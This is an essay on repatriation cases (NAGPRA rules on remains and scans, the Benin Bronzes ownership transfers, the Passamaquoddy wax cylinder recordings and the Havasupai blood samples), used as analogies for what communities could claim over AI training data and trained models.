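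The law treats biological samples, including extracted DNA, as human remains. A university therefore has to return the DNA it holds but can keep the file containing its sequence. Samples from living people can also qualify, though the Havasupai relied on other legal claims in the dispute over their blood samples.

The consent rule appears broader. Since January 2024, museums have had to obtain free, prior and informed consent before displaying, giving access to or allowing research on remains or cultural items. Research includes any study or "other means of acquiring or preserving information" about them. A tribe could argue that a new analysis of an old scan acquires information about its ancestor and so needs consent.

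That argument is probably wrong. Research on the remains requires consent, but the Department has decided that scans and other digital data are not remains. The National NAGPRA Program's *Guidance on the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act (NAGPRA)* (2024) describes research as generating information beyond what is already available, and allows museums to use old inventories, catalogue cards and accession records without asking for consent.

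Under this law, a scientist needs consent to drill an ancestor's tooth today but not to run new software on a scan from 1998. A developer who trained a model on a museum's photographs or bone measurements would not need consent either, though copyright, privacy law or a contract with the museum might still restrict them.

Tribes have a right to see existing records while the museum still controls the remains. They can ask for catalogues, studies and other data, which the Department says may include scans and photographs. The museum only has to give access to help determine affiliation, and the right ends when the museum sends the transfer statement. The Department advises tribes to make their requests as broad as possible. The rules don't require a museum to delete its copies or to tell a tribe who else has them.

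Tribes have more bargaining power over new data than over existing records, because a tribe can agree to a study on condition that it controls the results. NAGPRA does not prevent a museum from signing an agreement about older records, but a museum that already has its scans has little reason to do so other than goodwill.

Recordings and archives fall outside the law for the same reason. The Department refused a commenter's request to include songs, recordings, photographs and digital files in the definition of cultural patrimony. The Passamaquoddy therefore had to recover their wax cylinder recordings by agreement with the institutions that held them rather than through a NAGPRA claim.

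### How many ancestors have gone home

Progress was slow for the first three decades. Before the 2024 rules, institutions still had about half of the 200,000 ancestral remains they had reported, according to federal data cited by First American Art Magazine. Native News Online put the number they still had at more than 116,000. In June 2026 institutions still had tens of thousands of remains and items, according to the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs' *Schatz Presses Museums and Universities to Quickly Return Native Ancestral Remains* (2026). Senator Brian Schatz had written to 15 institutions, including Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, to ask why they still held them.

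By the end of 2025, Harvard's archaeology museum, the Peabody, had repatriated 5,464 ancestors and more than 20,000 funerary belongings, according to its *NAGPRA Data Visualizations*. Those ancestors were more than half of the total in its collection, and the museum was consulting tribes about another 24%.

Official statistics do not show how many ancestors have been reburied. The National Park Service counts the people whose remains "have not completed the NAGPRA process", meaning that the museum still has to consult tribes or publish a notice. Once the museum publishes the notice, they drop out of this count, even if it still holds their remains. Since 2024 the government has also collected copies of the transfer statements, but not records of physical transfers. The Department of the Interior says it does not collect those records because some tribes do not want an immediate move and public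 records could reveal sensitive information.

By January 2029, museums must consult tribes again about all the remains they had listed but never covered in a published notice, and update their inventories. A museum can get an extension only if most of the tribes it is consulting consent.

### Objections from museums and scientists

Critics of the 2023 rule argued that Congress had meant to balance the return of remains against the value of studying them, and one wrote that the new regulations would "make that balance go away entirely". The Department replied that Congress had settled that balance when it wrote the Act, and had not asked museums to weigh the two again in every case. The Act's text supports the Department, because it allows a scientific study of major benefit to the United States to delay a return but not prevent it. The new rules also require the tribes' consent to the study.

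The consent requirement is easier to challenge. The Act neither authorises nor prohibits research on remains awaiting return, and some museums argued that the Department had no power to demand consent. The Department relied on its general authority over Indian affairs and on the rule that courts should resolve ambiguities in such laws in favour of Indians. That rule is separate from deference to agencies, so it survives the Supreme Court's 2024 decision, but the requirement would be safer if Congress wrote it into the Act.

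Other critics thought geography was too weak a basis for returning remains, since peoples moved and governments expelled many of them from their land. The Department answered that tribes with historical ties to a place count as potential claimants even if they now live elsewhere. It also ranks geography below clearer evidence when claims compete. Remains could still go to the wrong people, but the old category had left tens of thousands of ancestors with no claimant.

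Museums also worried about their displays. Cultural Property News, which is critical of the rules, reported that some were closing galleries. The government's guidance does not require closures. A museum can cover the items with a screen or curtain while it consults the tribe, or leave an object on display if the tribe has already agreed.

The complaints about cost are more persuasive. The Department estimated that each notice costs a museum about $14,400, and one commenter estimated that staff time for a large physical transfer costs over $100,000. Tribes also bear costs because they have to answer invitations from many museums at once, and 18 comments asked for a dedicated grant programme for tribes and Native Hawaiian organisations. The Department gave museums five years to update their inventories, instead of the two it had proposed. It also pointed out that museums can work from existing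 records without inspecting all the remains.

Many tribes thought the rules did not go far enough, because the museum still decides whether a claim succeeds. The Department said only Congress could change this. Anyone can report a museum that breaks the rules. The basic penalty is $8,531 per violation, but the government can count each ancestor as a separate violation, so a large collection could become expensive to keep. Federal agencies do not face these penalties.

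## The Benin Bronzes: returning ownership without moving every object

The Benin Bronzes are the brass plaques, cast heads and ivory carvings that British forces took in 1897 from the royal palace of Benin, in what is now southern Nigeria. No statute like NAGPRA obliges museums to return them, but since 2021 museums in Europe and the United States have made Nigeria the legal owner of hundreds of them. In several agreements, the museums kept some of the objects on loan. A remedy for a trained model might also need to separate ownership from possession, since a developer that gives a community a copy of the weights still has them.

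### The raid and the sales

In January 1897 a British party of nine, with about 200 African porters, set out to force trade treaties on the Oba, the king of Benin. Attackers killed nearly all of them. The party's leader, J. R. Phillips, had already written that he hoped ivory from the palace would cover the cost of removing the Oba (Obiora 2025, *Traditional Institutions and Cultural Heritage Law*). In February British troops captured the city, exiled Oba Ovonramwen and plundered the palace.

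British forces took between 4,000 and 10,000 objects from Benin City in 1897, according to estimates cited by Osazuwa (2024) in *Case Review*. Many went to London for sale, and the German Federal Foreign Office says the proceeds helped pay for the expeditions of the time. Others passed through African and European traders in colonial Nigeria before reaching museums.

In 1935, Oba Akenzua II asked for the objects to be returned. Jesus College, Cambridge, gave up a bronze cockerel in October 2021, and the University of Aberdeen returned the sculpted head of an Oba a day later. Germany, the Smithsonian and London's Horniman Museum followed in 2022, and the Netherlands signed over 119 objects in February 2025, according to BellaNaija's *Olugbile Holloway On The Return & Significance of 119 Benin Bronzes*.

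### One event as proof for hundreds of objects

Berlin's Ethnological Museum had 514 historical objects from Benin. Koch (2023), the museum's director, sorts them by how the museum got them in *Kooperation und Restitution in musealen Handlungsfeldern*. The museum bought about 123 from English auction houses and dealers, mostly between 1898 and 1901. Another 234 came from sellers in Germany who had acquired them in Africa, and 129 came from various collectors, dealers and travellers. The source of about 20 can no longer be established.

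Documents link only about a quarter of the collection to the English sales. For the rest, Koch argues that without the plunder of the palace, the overwhelming majority of the objects would never have come on the market. This argument is strong for the group as a whole but weaker for any single piece. Koch notes that a few pieces had entered the collection before the raid, yet the museum's parent body, the Prussian Cultural Heritage Foundation, transferred ownership of its entire Benin holdings.

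The same reasoning would probably have failed in a German court. A claimant there must prove ownership, claims from the colonial period are too old to bring, and the treaties protecting cultural property do not apply to events before they took effect. Koch concludes that the museum's purchases were legally valid and that the reasons for return were moral and political. Nigeria asked Cambridge in January 2022 for everything "known or presumed" to come from the 1897 expedition, according to the magazine The Republic, and Cambridge accepted the claim.

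Acquisition records often document only the latest sale. Cologne's ethnological museum owns a copper-alloy charm from Benin, and its catalogue entry, Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Ighẹghan*, lists a purchase in Paris in March 1944 through the dealer Hildebrand Gurlitt. That record doesn't show how the charm left Benin, where the raid took place in 1897. The purchase also raises the question of whether an owner in occupied France gave the charm up under pressure.

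Digital Benin, an online catalogue launched in November 2022 with funding from the Siemens Art Foundation, brings together information on Benin objects in public collections worldwide. A claimant in Benin City no longer has to write to each museum to learn what it holds. The catalogue does not cover private collections or include details that museums never recorded.

Communities rarely have such a list for training data, so a presumption like Koch's would help them only after they had shown that the developer used a particular scraped collection. They could then stop arguing over each clip separately.

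### Owned by Nigeria, kept in Berlin

Germany and Nigeria's *Joint Declaration on the Return of Benin Bronzes and Bilateral Museum Cooperation* (2022) is the framework for the German returns. The two governments wanted all 1,130 bronzes then identified in German public museums returned "unconditionally". They left the terms to contracts between each museum and Nigeria's National Commission for Museums and Monuments, the federal body responsible for antiquities.

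Berlin signed its contract on 25 August 2022. According to the Prussian Cultural Heritage Foundation's *Return of the Berlin Benin bronzes* (2022), the commission received title to 512 works, in addition to two that Berlin had handed over in July, and about a third stayed in Berlin on loan for an initial ten years.

Physical returns have been much slower than the transfer of ownership. Ten Berlin objects went to Nigeria in December 2022, which left more than 300 Nigerian-owned objects in Germany, not counting the 168 on loan. Staatliche Museen zu Berlin (2024) announced that the commission's director general, Olugbile Holloway, inspected Benin objects in the Berlin storerooms in late November 2024 and discussed the next physical returns.

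Nigeria gained control over the display. Holloway's predecessor, Abba Isa Tijani, agreed the list of loans and approved the exhibition texts and plans. The museum cut the number of originals on show to less than a quarter and replaced a planned wall of plaques with a video of ten people involved in the return.

These agreements barely cover income. The declaration has no clause on it, and the foundation announced no loan fee. Negotiators dealing with a commercial model would have to write their own income terms, because a speech model can earn far more than a museum display.

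Other museums have made similar agreements. The Art Newspaper (2022) reported the terms of Cologne's agreement, and Harris (2022) reported the Smithsonian's in *US campaign group sues Smithsonian over return of Benin Bronzes to Nigeria*. The most recent is the University of Cambridge's, which the university describes in *Cambridge University returns legal ownership of 116 Benin artefacts*.

| Museum | Title passed | Objects transferred | Staying on loan | First term of the loan |
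|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnological Museum, Berlin | 2022 | 514 | 168 | Ten years |
| Rautenstrauch-Joest-Museum, Cologne | 2022 | 92 | 37 | "Long-term" |
| Smithsonian, Washington | 2022 | 29 | 9 | On show until the end of 2026 |
| Museum of Archaeology and Anthropology, Cambridge | 2026 | 116 | 17 | Three years |

The British Museum cannot sign a contract like Berlin's, because a 1963 act prevents it from giving up objects. It and the Victoria and Albert Museum have instead lent the Asante court in Ghana gold regalia that British forces looted in the 19th century, as Saumarez Smith (2025) describes in *Factum Foundation, the Benin bronzes, and the Museum of West African Art*. The London museums still own the regalia, so the court would have to return them if the museums declined to renew the loan. The Berlin museum is the borrower, and needs Nigeria's agreement to keep any object past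 the end of its loan.

For a trained model, title without possession would mean that a community owned the weights, or a share in them, and licensed them back to the developer on conditions. Berlin's contract is evidence that a powerful institution will accept such an arrangement. But that contract has a single borrower, which signed it, whereas people who had already downloaded open weights would not be parties to the license.

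### The Oba, the commission and the governor

Museums preferred to deal with a government, so the commission signed the contracts. But the British took the bronzes in 1897 from a kingdom, whose present ruler, Oba Ewuare II, descends from the exiled Ovonramwen. In 2017 he announced a royal museum for the bronzes. The governor of Edo State, Godwin Obaseki, backed a different project, the Edo Museum of West African Art, which a private trust was developing. It reportedly raised more than $25 million, and the German government contributed €6.8 million. The quarrel between the two men had a long history, because the British had made one of Obaseki's ancestors paramount ruler after they deposed Ovonramwen.

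In March 2023, shortly before leaving office, President Muhammadu Buhari issued an order giving the Oba of Benin ownership of the looted objects. TheWill's *FG Cedes Exclusive Custody Of Repatriated Bini Artefacts To Oba Of Benin* quotes the order, which requires that they be handed over to him "from wherever and whenever" they enter Nigeria. Under the order, the Oba manages the places that hold them, and nobody may remove them without his written consent.

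Some museums stopped returning objects after the order. It led Cambridge to suspend its return of more than 100 objects for three years, although the university's governing council had backed Nigeria's claim and the Charity Commission had approved the return. In Germany, the main opposition party asked the government to secure public access before any more returns, and the far-right AfD asked it to end them (Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien* (2023)). The German side answered that the return was unconditional and that Nigeria could decide what to do with its property. Laurens Kasteleijn, an art law consultant, told Artnet News that the order would make returns easier because it removed the argument that modern Nigeria was the wrong recipient.

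Obiora thinks critics misunderstood customary ownership when they feared that the bronzes had become one man's private property. In the land case *Amodu Tijani*, the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British colonies, relied on a report that compared a West African chief to a trustee who holds land for the community's use. By the same logic, the Oba owns the bronzes on behalf of the people of Benin and cannot make decisions about the objects alone. A court might not extend a ruling about land to the bronzes, however, and the people concerned have had little say so far. Obiora writes that they were mostly bystanders to the feud.

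In February 2025 the Oba and the commission reached a settlement. The Oba still owns the bronzes, and the commission manages their return, conservation, storage and exhibition with his permission (Restitution Matters' *Nigerian national Commission signs historic agreement with Oba of Benin*). Holloway told Reuters that the Oba lacked the infrastructure to care for them, according to TimesLIVE's *Nigerian museum agrees with royal ruler on custody of Benin bronzes* (2025). Obiora responds that colonial powers used the same excuse to keep the bronzes. Saumarez Smith thinks the balance is about right, because Nigerian governments change quickly and the monarchy is centuries older than the country.

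Whether or not the agreement was fair, it gave museums a single body to deal with without requiring either party to give up its claim. A people whose council, archive trustees and families all claim to speak for the same recordings could do something similar by making one body the owner and another the manager.

The governor's museum, renamed the Museum of West African Art, shows what can happen when funders back a project before the claimants agree. Protesters stormed the site in November 2025, just before it was due to open, and the museum postponed the opening indefinitely. The Oba supported the protesters and wants the building for the bronzes. The museum denies that it ever presented itself as the royal museum, but Saumarez Smith, whose foundation worked with it, insists that it presented itself as the bronzes' permanent home.

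### The claim by descendants of enslaved people

In the United States, Deadria Farmer-Paellmann and her organisation, the Restitution Study Group, sued the Smithsonian on 7 October 2022 to stop it from transferring its 29 bronzes. She says her ancestors were among the people the kingdom sold into slavery. Portuguese traders paid for captives, as well as for ivory and pepper, with brass bracelets called manillas, and Benin's casters used manillas to make the bronzes. The group argues that giving the bronzes to the Oba would therefore reward the heirs of the sellers and deprive the descendants of the people sold.

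Geochemists have since supported the first step. In a 2023 study that Koch describes, they analysed 67 manillas from shipwrecks and land sites and traced the brass mainly to the Rhineland. No such test can connect a plaque with a particular person. Historians also disagree about Benin's part in the trade. Some describe a ban on selling its own citizens and a long embargo on selling men, while others put sales at up to 3,000 people a year at the kingdom's height.

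The courts never ruled on that history. On 14 October 2022 a federal judge refused an emergency order, holding that even a proven ancestral link would be too "attenuated" to count as a legal injury. The Smithsonian had transferred title three days earlier. In *Farmer-Paellmann et al v. Smithsonian Institution* (2023), the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit as moot and added that the plaintiffs lacked standing. It also found no valid legal claim, since Congress lets the Smithsonian transfer works and the United States, not any group of citizens, holds title to the collection. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2024 (Sutton, 2024).

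The descendants still have a moral claim after these rulings, and museums could meet part of it without blocking a return. African Americans can see the nine works still in Washington, though the Smithsonian did not borrow them for that reason. The speed of the transfer also matters, because if a developer settles quickly with one claimant, it may be too late for a court to stop the settlement when a rival objects.

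### Who controls the scans

A museum can return an object and keep its photographs and 3D scans, which are the part of the collection that someone could use to train a model. In their declaration, the German and Nigerian governments agreed that sharing documentation was important, but they left digitisation and copyright to the individual contracts, so there is no general rule in the declaration about who controls the images.

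In November 2022, Factum Foundation, which makes detailed 3D records of artworks, trained staff from the commission and the planned Edo museum, who scanned 35 objects in Lagos and Benin City. A second course would have taught them to print copies, perhaps in wax for Benin's traditional bronze casters. The commission had given permission, and everyone assumed that the palace agreed because the Oba's eldest son sat on the museum's board.

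After the 2023 order the foundation decided that it needed the Oba's explicit permission, but the museum did not ask for it and the project ended. Saumarez Smith, who directs the foundation's London office, says the underlying principle is that digital data belongs to the custodian of the original, whoever recorded it. Some other organisations claim ownership of what they scan. He argues that modern facsimiles are so convincing that control of the file matters almost as much as control of the object. If he is right, a museum that scans its bronzes before returning them keeps much of their value, and the claimants should decide whether to scan.

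The word "custodian" weakens the principle, because the museum is the custodian until the objects are returned. Taken literally, the principle would let a museum scan everything the week before the handover. Factum was stricter in practice and also dropped its plans to scan Benin objects in other museums. A clearer rule would let claimants decide from the moment a museum accepts their claim. This rule would have drawbacks. When this project stopped, Nigerian staff lost the rest of their training. The rule would also come too late for images that museums have already published, which anyone may have copied.

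### Returns in 2026

On 8 February 2026 Cambridge transferred title to its 116 objects to the commission, citing the agreement with the palace. In late June Switzerland returned 18 objects, which were displayed at the National Museum in Lagos before the Oba took possession of them. On 20 October a museum director from Zwolle, in the Netherlands, handed a plaque to the Oba after years of provenance research, according to Artdaily's *Dutch museum returns Benin bronze plaque to royal palace* (2026). In early November the Oba said he expected 40 more objects from Sweden within the week (allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026)).

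Germany was the first country to promise all its Benin Bronzes, but it has yet to deliver most of them. *Switzerland Returns 18 Artefacts To Benin Palace* (Ero, 2026) reports that in July the Oba pressed Germany to honour the 2022 agreement and send more than 1,000 works.

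## The Passamaquoddy wax cylinders: returning recordings that can be copied

The US Library of Congress holds a set of wax cylinders from 1890, the oldest ethnographic field recordings known to survive. It gave digital copies of the sound to the Passamaquoddy, a people of eastern Maine and New Brunswick, and kept the cylinders. By contrast, museums gave Nigeria ownership of the Benin Bronzes and kept some of the objects. A copy is the easiest thing for an AI developer to hand over, so the Passamaquoddy case is a useful test of how far a copy can repair the harm.

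### How the recordings left Maine

The anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes borrowed a phonograph from Thomas Edison to test before an expedition to the Southwest. In March 1890, he spent three days in the border town of Calais recording Passamaquoddy men singing, telling stories and counting to twenty. Each cylinder held two or three minutes, so many of the songs and stories are fragments. In *Contribution to Passamaquoddy Folk-Lore*, Fewkes wrote that the phonograph would help preserve "the songs and tales of races which are fast becoming extinct", and that most of the Passamaquoddy he met were ready to assist. Their agreement to be recorded was not agreement to whatever the owners of the recordings might later do with them.

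Accounts differ on how many cylinders Fewkes made. The Library of Congress' *Ancestral Voices* gives 36, of which 31 survive because five were damaged. Jane Anderson, in *From Creative Commons to Local Contexts*, gives 31, which is probably a count of the survivors. Fewkes's own list runs from 1 to 35 and skips 16 and 28, which makes 33. It has only one entry for the Snake Dance song, but the Library says he recorded two versions, so the list is probably incomplete. A total of 36 made and 31 surviving fits the evidence best. Fewkes's dates for the visit also conflict. His article gives April and the spoken announcement on one cylinder gives February, while the Library uses March.

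The language and the names of two singers, Peter Selmore and Noel Joseph, were enough to identify the recordings as Passamaquoddy. The cylinders' custody is harder to trace. According to *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026), they reached Harvard's Peabody Museum between 1890 and 1910 and then dropped out of sight. The Peabody passed them to the Library of Congress in 1970 as part of an exchange, according to the Library's *Rare Native American Wax Cylinders Find a New Generation* (2023).

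From 1977 to 1987 the Library copied thousands of old cylinders to tape, and its staff took cassettes to about 100 tribal communities. The Passamaquoddy got theirs in the early 1980s (accounts range from 1980 to 1982, but the Library says its visits began in 1983). Wax wears down each time someone plays it, and the copies were so poor that David Francis, the tribe's language specialist, could transcribe only four cylinders (Mukurtu's *Passamaquoddy People*). The tribe had not known about the recordings before then. According to the Maine Secretary of State's *Passamaquoddy Wax Cylinder Recordings*, it also learned that the public had been able to hear sacred material, including a funeral ceremony, for years.

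### What the tribe received and what the Library kept

In 2015 the Library's engineers played the cylinders on an Archéophone, a modern French cylinder player, and cleaned up the resulting files. Anderson and a colleague, Kimberly Christen, helped the tribe negotiate the return, which they describe in detail in *Decolonizing Attribution* (Anderson and Christen, 2019). On 14 May 2016 Guha Shankar of the Library's American Folklife Center went to Calais and left the files on hard drives, with Fewkes's field notes, in the care of the tribal historian, Donald Soctomah.

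The Library had agreed to return the files without expecting any information back, but the elders offered a good deal. Molly Neptune Parker, a fluent speaker, and two other members identified a third singer in the cleaned-up recordings as Perle Lacoute, the brother of Parker's grandmother. Parker had never heard his voice. Fewkes had written Lacoute's name once, at the top of a page in his notebook. The Library added the name to the catalogue in June 2018.

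Elders were willing to share over 70% of the recordings for public education, leaving at most nine that they were unwilling to share. They set three conditions: the record had to include Passamaquoddy names, nobody could use the recordings commercially, and the Library had to direct users to the tribe as the primary authority.

| | Passamaquoddy Tribe | Library of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinders | None | All 31, in a conservation centre in Virginia |
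| Sound files | Digital copies on hard drives | The preservation masters, restored versions and older tapes |
| Catalogue record | Supplied titles, transcriptions and names | Runs the catalogue, where the collection still has Fewkes's name |
| Copyright in the 1890 sound | None | None claimed; earlier records named Harvard as rights holder |
| Public access | Runs its own site and consents to the Library's | Publishes with the consent of the tribe and the Peabody |

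It is unclear whether the recordings are still under copyright. According to Anderson's earlier account, they are protected until 2067, but according to the 2026 guidance, they are in the public domain. A 2018 US law may explain the change, because it ended protection for recordings published before 1923. However, the law kept unpublished recordings protected until 2067, and Fewkes does not seem to have published the cylinders, so the earlier account may still be right. Either way, the tribe does not own the rights, because Fewkes made the recordings.

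Washington State University's *The Passamaquoddy Reclaim Their Culture Through Digital Repatriation* describes the Library as giving the tribe "curatorial control", which is accurate for the tribe's own website. On the Library's site, the tribe has control only as long as the Library keeps asking it, and none of the accounts mentions a term that would require the Library to withdraw a recording if the tribe changed its mind. The tribe could not have used NAGPRA to force a better deal, because the law does not cover recordings.

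### Traditional Knowledge Labels

The elders' conditions appear in the Library's catalogue as Traditional Knowledge Labels, short notices in which a community explains where material comes from and how others should use it. Local Contexts, a non-profit that Anderson and Christen started in 2010, supplies 30 labels. Each has a fixed icon, a title and an identifier, and the community rewrites the description in its own words. Only communities can apply labels. A museum that suspects it holds Indigenous material can add a separate notice as a placeholder until the community responds.

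The Passamaquoddy chose three, and the Passamaquoddy Tribe publishes their wording on its own site:

- *Elihtasik* ("how it is done") covers attribution. Users should credit the individual singers, the Passamaquoddy as a people, or the Passamaquoddy Tribe.
- *Ekehkimkewey* ("educational") marks recordings that people may use and share for teaching.
- *Ma yut monuwasiw* ("this is not sold") rules out commercial use, including production for profit for non-Passamaquoddy people.

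The Library of Congress' catalogue record for the recording *Passamaquoddy description of the Snake song and dance* includes all three labels in its rights section, with links to the tribe's site. To do this, the Library created a place for labels in MARC, the standard format for library catalogues, and a new field in the data that other software can read. It can now add labels to records in any collection.

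The labels are requests. Anderson and Christen first tried to write licences modelled on those of Creative Commons, a non-profit whose standard licences let authors permit reuse of their work. But only a copyright holder can license a work, and the community rarely holds the copyright. Te Hiku Media could put its kaitiakitanga licence on Māori speech because contributors had given it the recordings. The Passamaquoddy had nothing to license. As Anderson puts it, the labels "cannot restrict material". If someone sells a remix of the Snake Song against the tribe's wishes, the tribe cannot sue over the label.

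Anderson also sees an advantage in the labels' lack of legal force. At a September 2026 webinar that Creative Commons reported, she said that several communities can put different labels on the same item, and that this leaves them room to settle their differences internally. That is a reasonable point about peoples whose families or councils disagree, but it is of little use against a company that has no relationship with any of them.

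The tribe probably has ordinary copyright in what its members have added. Dwayne Tomah, a fluent speaker from the Sipayik reservation, has recorded a new telling of the Snake Song story, and elders wrote the transcription. These are recent works by living people, so the tribe or its members could license them or sue over copying.

### What a web crawler would copy

The labels are attached to the catalogue record and the web page. A crawler that saves the page as text will also save the wording of the labels, though a developer may later split the page and separate that wording from the transcription. A crawler that saves only the sound file misses the labels. Anderson and colleagues write that labels carry a community's presence forward as an item circulates. This is plausible when archives exchange whole records, but much less so for training sets, which rarely keep such notes.

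The Snake Song is also on the web without labels. Fewkes printed its words and melody in his 1890 article, which Project Gutenberg put online in 2006, with sound clips, under terms that allow reuse with "almost no restrictions". Developers have often trained language models on Project Gutenberg's books. Even a company that excluded every labelled page at the Library could still train on the song.

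Restoration has made the recordings more useful to developers. The tape was barely intelligible in the 1980s, but the Library's page for the Snake Song now has clean audio beside a Passamaquoddy transcription, suitable for training a speech recogniser. The whole collection is about 90 minutes long, far too little to build a recogniser from it alone. It could still matter for a language in which only about 12% of the tribe's members are fluent.

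Most crawlers that respect any limits follow robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages they should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and the file has no way to state a condition such as "education only". Crawlers could be built to check for the labels, because each label has an identifier and Local Contexts offers an interface that other software can query. A willing developer could then drop every file whose record contains a label. The 2026 guidance lists libraries, museums, universities and a data registry among its examples of adopters, but no AI developer or crawler operator. Some may honour the labels without being listed, but Local Contexts would have good reason to mention a developer that did.

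Local Contexts and Creative Commons wrote that guidance together, mainly for museums and archives. They recommend using labels and Creative Commons licences side by side, in the same metadata field. They discuss AI only briefly, objecting both to leaving Indigenous peoples out of datasets and to reusing their data without consent. They also accept that a label and a licence can conflict. A museum might release a photograph under a licence that allows any use with credit, while the community has labelled it for community use only. They recommend dialogue in such cases, but a company that wanted the photograph for training would already have the copyright holder's permission, and so little reason to talk.

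Creative Commons proposed a separate system, CC signals, in June 2025. The steward of a collection would use the signals to tell AI developers what it expects in return for training on the collection, such as credit or a financial contribution. The Library would presumably be the steward of its own copies, so the tribe would again depend on an institution to pass on its wishes.

Keeping recordings off the open web protects them better than labelling them, because an ordinary crawler cannot reach files behind a login, although a member with access could still copy them. The tribe's site runs on Mukurtu, software that lets a community decide who can see each item. On one Aboriginal Australian site, access to some material depends on gender. Christen manages Mukurtu, and more than 600 groups have used it.

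### Archival protocols and the pace of consent

Other archives can follow the Protocols for Native American Archival Materials, professional guidelines that the First Archivist Circle wrote in 2007 and the Society of American Archivists endorsed in 2018. An archive that follows them consults tribes about who should have access to sensitive material. The protocols, like the labels, are voluntary.

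Consulting communities and labeling recordings is slow. Minks, Ridge and colleagues (2026), in *Indigenous Media Portal*, describe a University of Oklahoma project with eight tribal partners. The main difficulty there is the volume of material, and access to Native American material shrinks when consultations fall behind for lack of staff. At the Library of Congress, three years passed between the first new transfers of the Passamaquoddy cylinders in 2015 and the first public record with labels in April 2018. The work covered 31 of the roughly 9,000 Native American cylinders the Library holds.

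Nobody can consult at this pace for a training set of hundreds of thousands of hours, but that does not justify including everything in the meantime. The Library was dealing with recordings it already had, while a developer can leave out material that nobody has cleared.

### Whether a returned copy is restitution

The best argument that returning copies is a remedy is that it let the Passamaquoddy hear their ancestors again. The wax cylinders could not have done that, because they need specialist equipment and wear out with use. When Shankar's party played the files in Calais, an elder, Gracie Davis, began to sing along with a trading song that her sister had taught her, and others joined in. Within a year or so, children in the tribe's immersion preschool were learning it from her. The Library of Congress' *Native American Heritage Month* reports that in June 2018 Tomah performed a war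 song that nobody had sung in public for 128 years. The Library's copies do not reduce these benefits, and they safeguard recordings that Harvard once lost track of. Most of these accounts come from people who worked on the project, but the tribe also writes on its site that the recordings "are dear to us".

The counterargument is that Fewkes took control over who could listen as well as the sound, and whoever holds a second copy still has that control. For example, the tribe received cassette copies of recordings that included a funeral ceremony, but the public could still hear it. Anderson and Christen report that the community insisted on a complete repatriation and saw the files as an initial step towards control over use and circulation. Soctomah told Maine Public, in WITF's *Historic recordings revitalize language for Passamaquoddy tribal members*, that he wanted a website where the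 tribe controls its stories, without outsiders trying to take over or commercialise them.

The first argument is convincing for songs that the elders wanted people to hear, and the second for anything they would have kept private. The project that began in 2015 came much closer to restitution than the cassettes did, mainly because the Library asked before it published and partly because the sound was better. The Library could go further at little cost by transferring title to the cylinders and master files to the tribe and borrowing them back, as Berlin did with its Benin bronzes. A contract could then make the tribe's consent a condition of the loan, though that would not recall the copies already on the web.

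A community that received only a copy of a speech model trained on its recordings would be in much the same position as the Passamaquoddy in the early 1980s. It might find the model useful, but the developer would still decide who else could use it.

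## The Havasupai blood samples and the Cali Fund for genetic data

In 2010 Arizona State University returned blood that members of the Havasupai Tribe had given for diabetes research, after its scientists had also used the blood for other studies. The university could do this because it knew whose blood it was and still had samples in a freezer. Open databases hold genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes, often without a reliable record of where they came from. In 2024 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on a different remedy for such data, the Cali Fund. Companies should pay a share of their income into it, without anyone having to prove whose material they used.

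### Blood given for diabetes research

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people, live in a village in a side canyon of the Grand Canyon. By 1991 more than half of the women and over a third of the men had diabetes. In 1989 a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at the university who had long worked with the tribe, for help with the disease. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, and they planned health education, blood tests and a search for a genetic cause. Markow was also interested in schizophrenia. According to the court record, Martin doubted that the tribe would be interested in it, but Markow sought money for a schizophrenia study before the team collected any blood.

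The researchers took the blood between 1990 and 1994. Accounts of the number of donors range from about 100 to more than 200. The stated purpose on the consent form was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Many donors spoke English as a second language, and they said the researchers had told them the project was about diabetes. Markow has maintained that she had permission for wider genetic research.

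The team found no genetic explanation for the tribe's diabetes, but it and other scientists went on using the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the origins of Native Americans. Read literally, the consent form covers schizophrenia. It is much harder to read it as covering research on ancient migration, which is not a disorder. The donors had little reason to expect either use.

The tribe learned of this in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a member studying at the university, attended a doctoral student's defence of a thesis based on Havasupai DNA. She asked whether he had permission to use it. The tribe then banned the university's employees from its reservation. By one count, scientists had produced 23 papers, articles and dissertations from the samples, 15 of them on subjects other than diabetes.

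### Two lawsuits and no ruling on consent

In 2004, Tilousi and other members sued the Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the university, over what had happened to their blood and the distress it caused them. The tribe sued separately for $50 million, claiming an injury to itself as a people that did not depend on any one donor's consent form.

The cases went to federal court and back to the state courts, where the parties argued mainly about the plaintiffs' notices of claim. Under Arizona law, anyone who wants to sue a public body must first send a notice that names a sum for which they would settle and gives facts to support it. A trial judge dismissed both cases in 2007 because the notices lacked enough detail. An appeals court reinstated them in November 2008 by two votes to one.

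The members and the tribe therefore kept their separate claims, but no court decided whether the consent was valid, who owned the blood, or whether a people can sue over the misuse of its members' samples. Precedent on ownership was unfavourable, since the California Supreme Court had ruled in 1990 that a patient did not own the cells his doctors had removed and turned into a commercial cell line.

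### The settlement and what it left in place

The regents settled in April 2010. They paid $700,000 to 41 members, an average of about $17,000 each, and returned the remaining blood samples. They also promised scholarships and help finding money for a clinic and a high school. Havasupai members went to the campus to collect the blood and sang over the opened freezer. The university had spent about $1.7 million fighting the lawsuits.

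Three things stayed as they were:

- **Published papers.** Journals did not withdraw them. A 1993 article on immune-system genes, with the tribe's name in its title, is still free to read online.
- **Derived data.** The papers contain gene frequencies and other measurements, which any scientist can reuse. Handing back a tube of blood does not remove a number from a table, just as the burial of the Ancient One did not remove his genome from scientists' files.
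- **Samples sent elsewhere.** Researchers had shared blood and DNA with colleagues at other institutions. The university could return only what it still had, and the other laboratories were not parties to the settlement.

A developer that returned a community's recordings but kept the model would leave that community in a similar position. The Havasupai did gain something that the Passamaquoddy did not, because the supply of blood, unlike a sound file, is limited. The university has none left to test, so it cannot start another study.

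### Group harm

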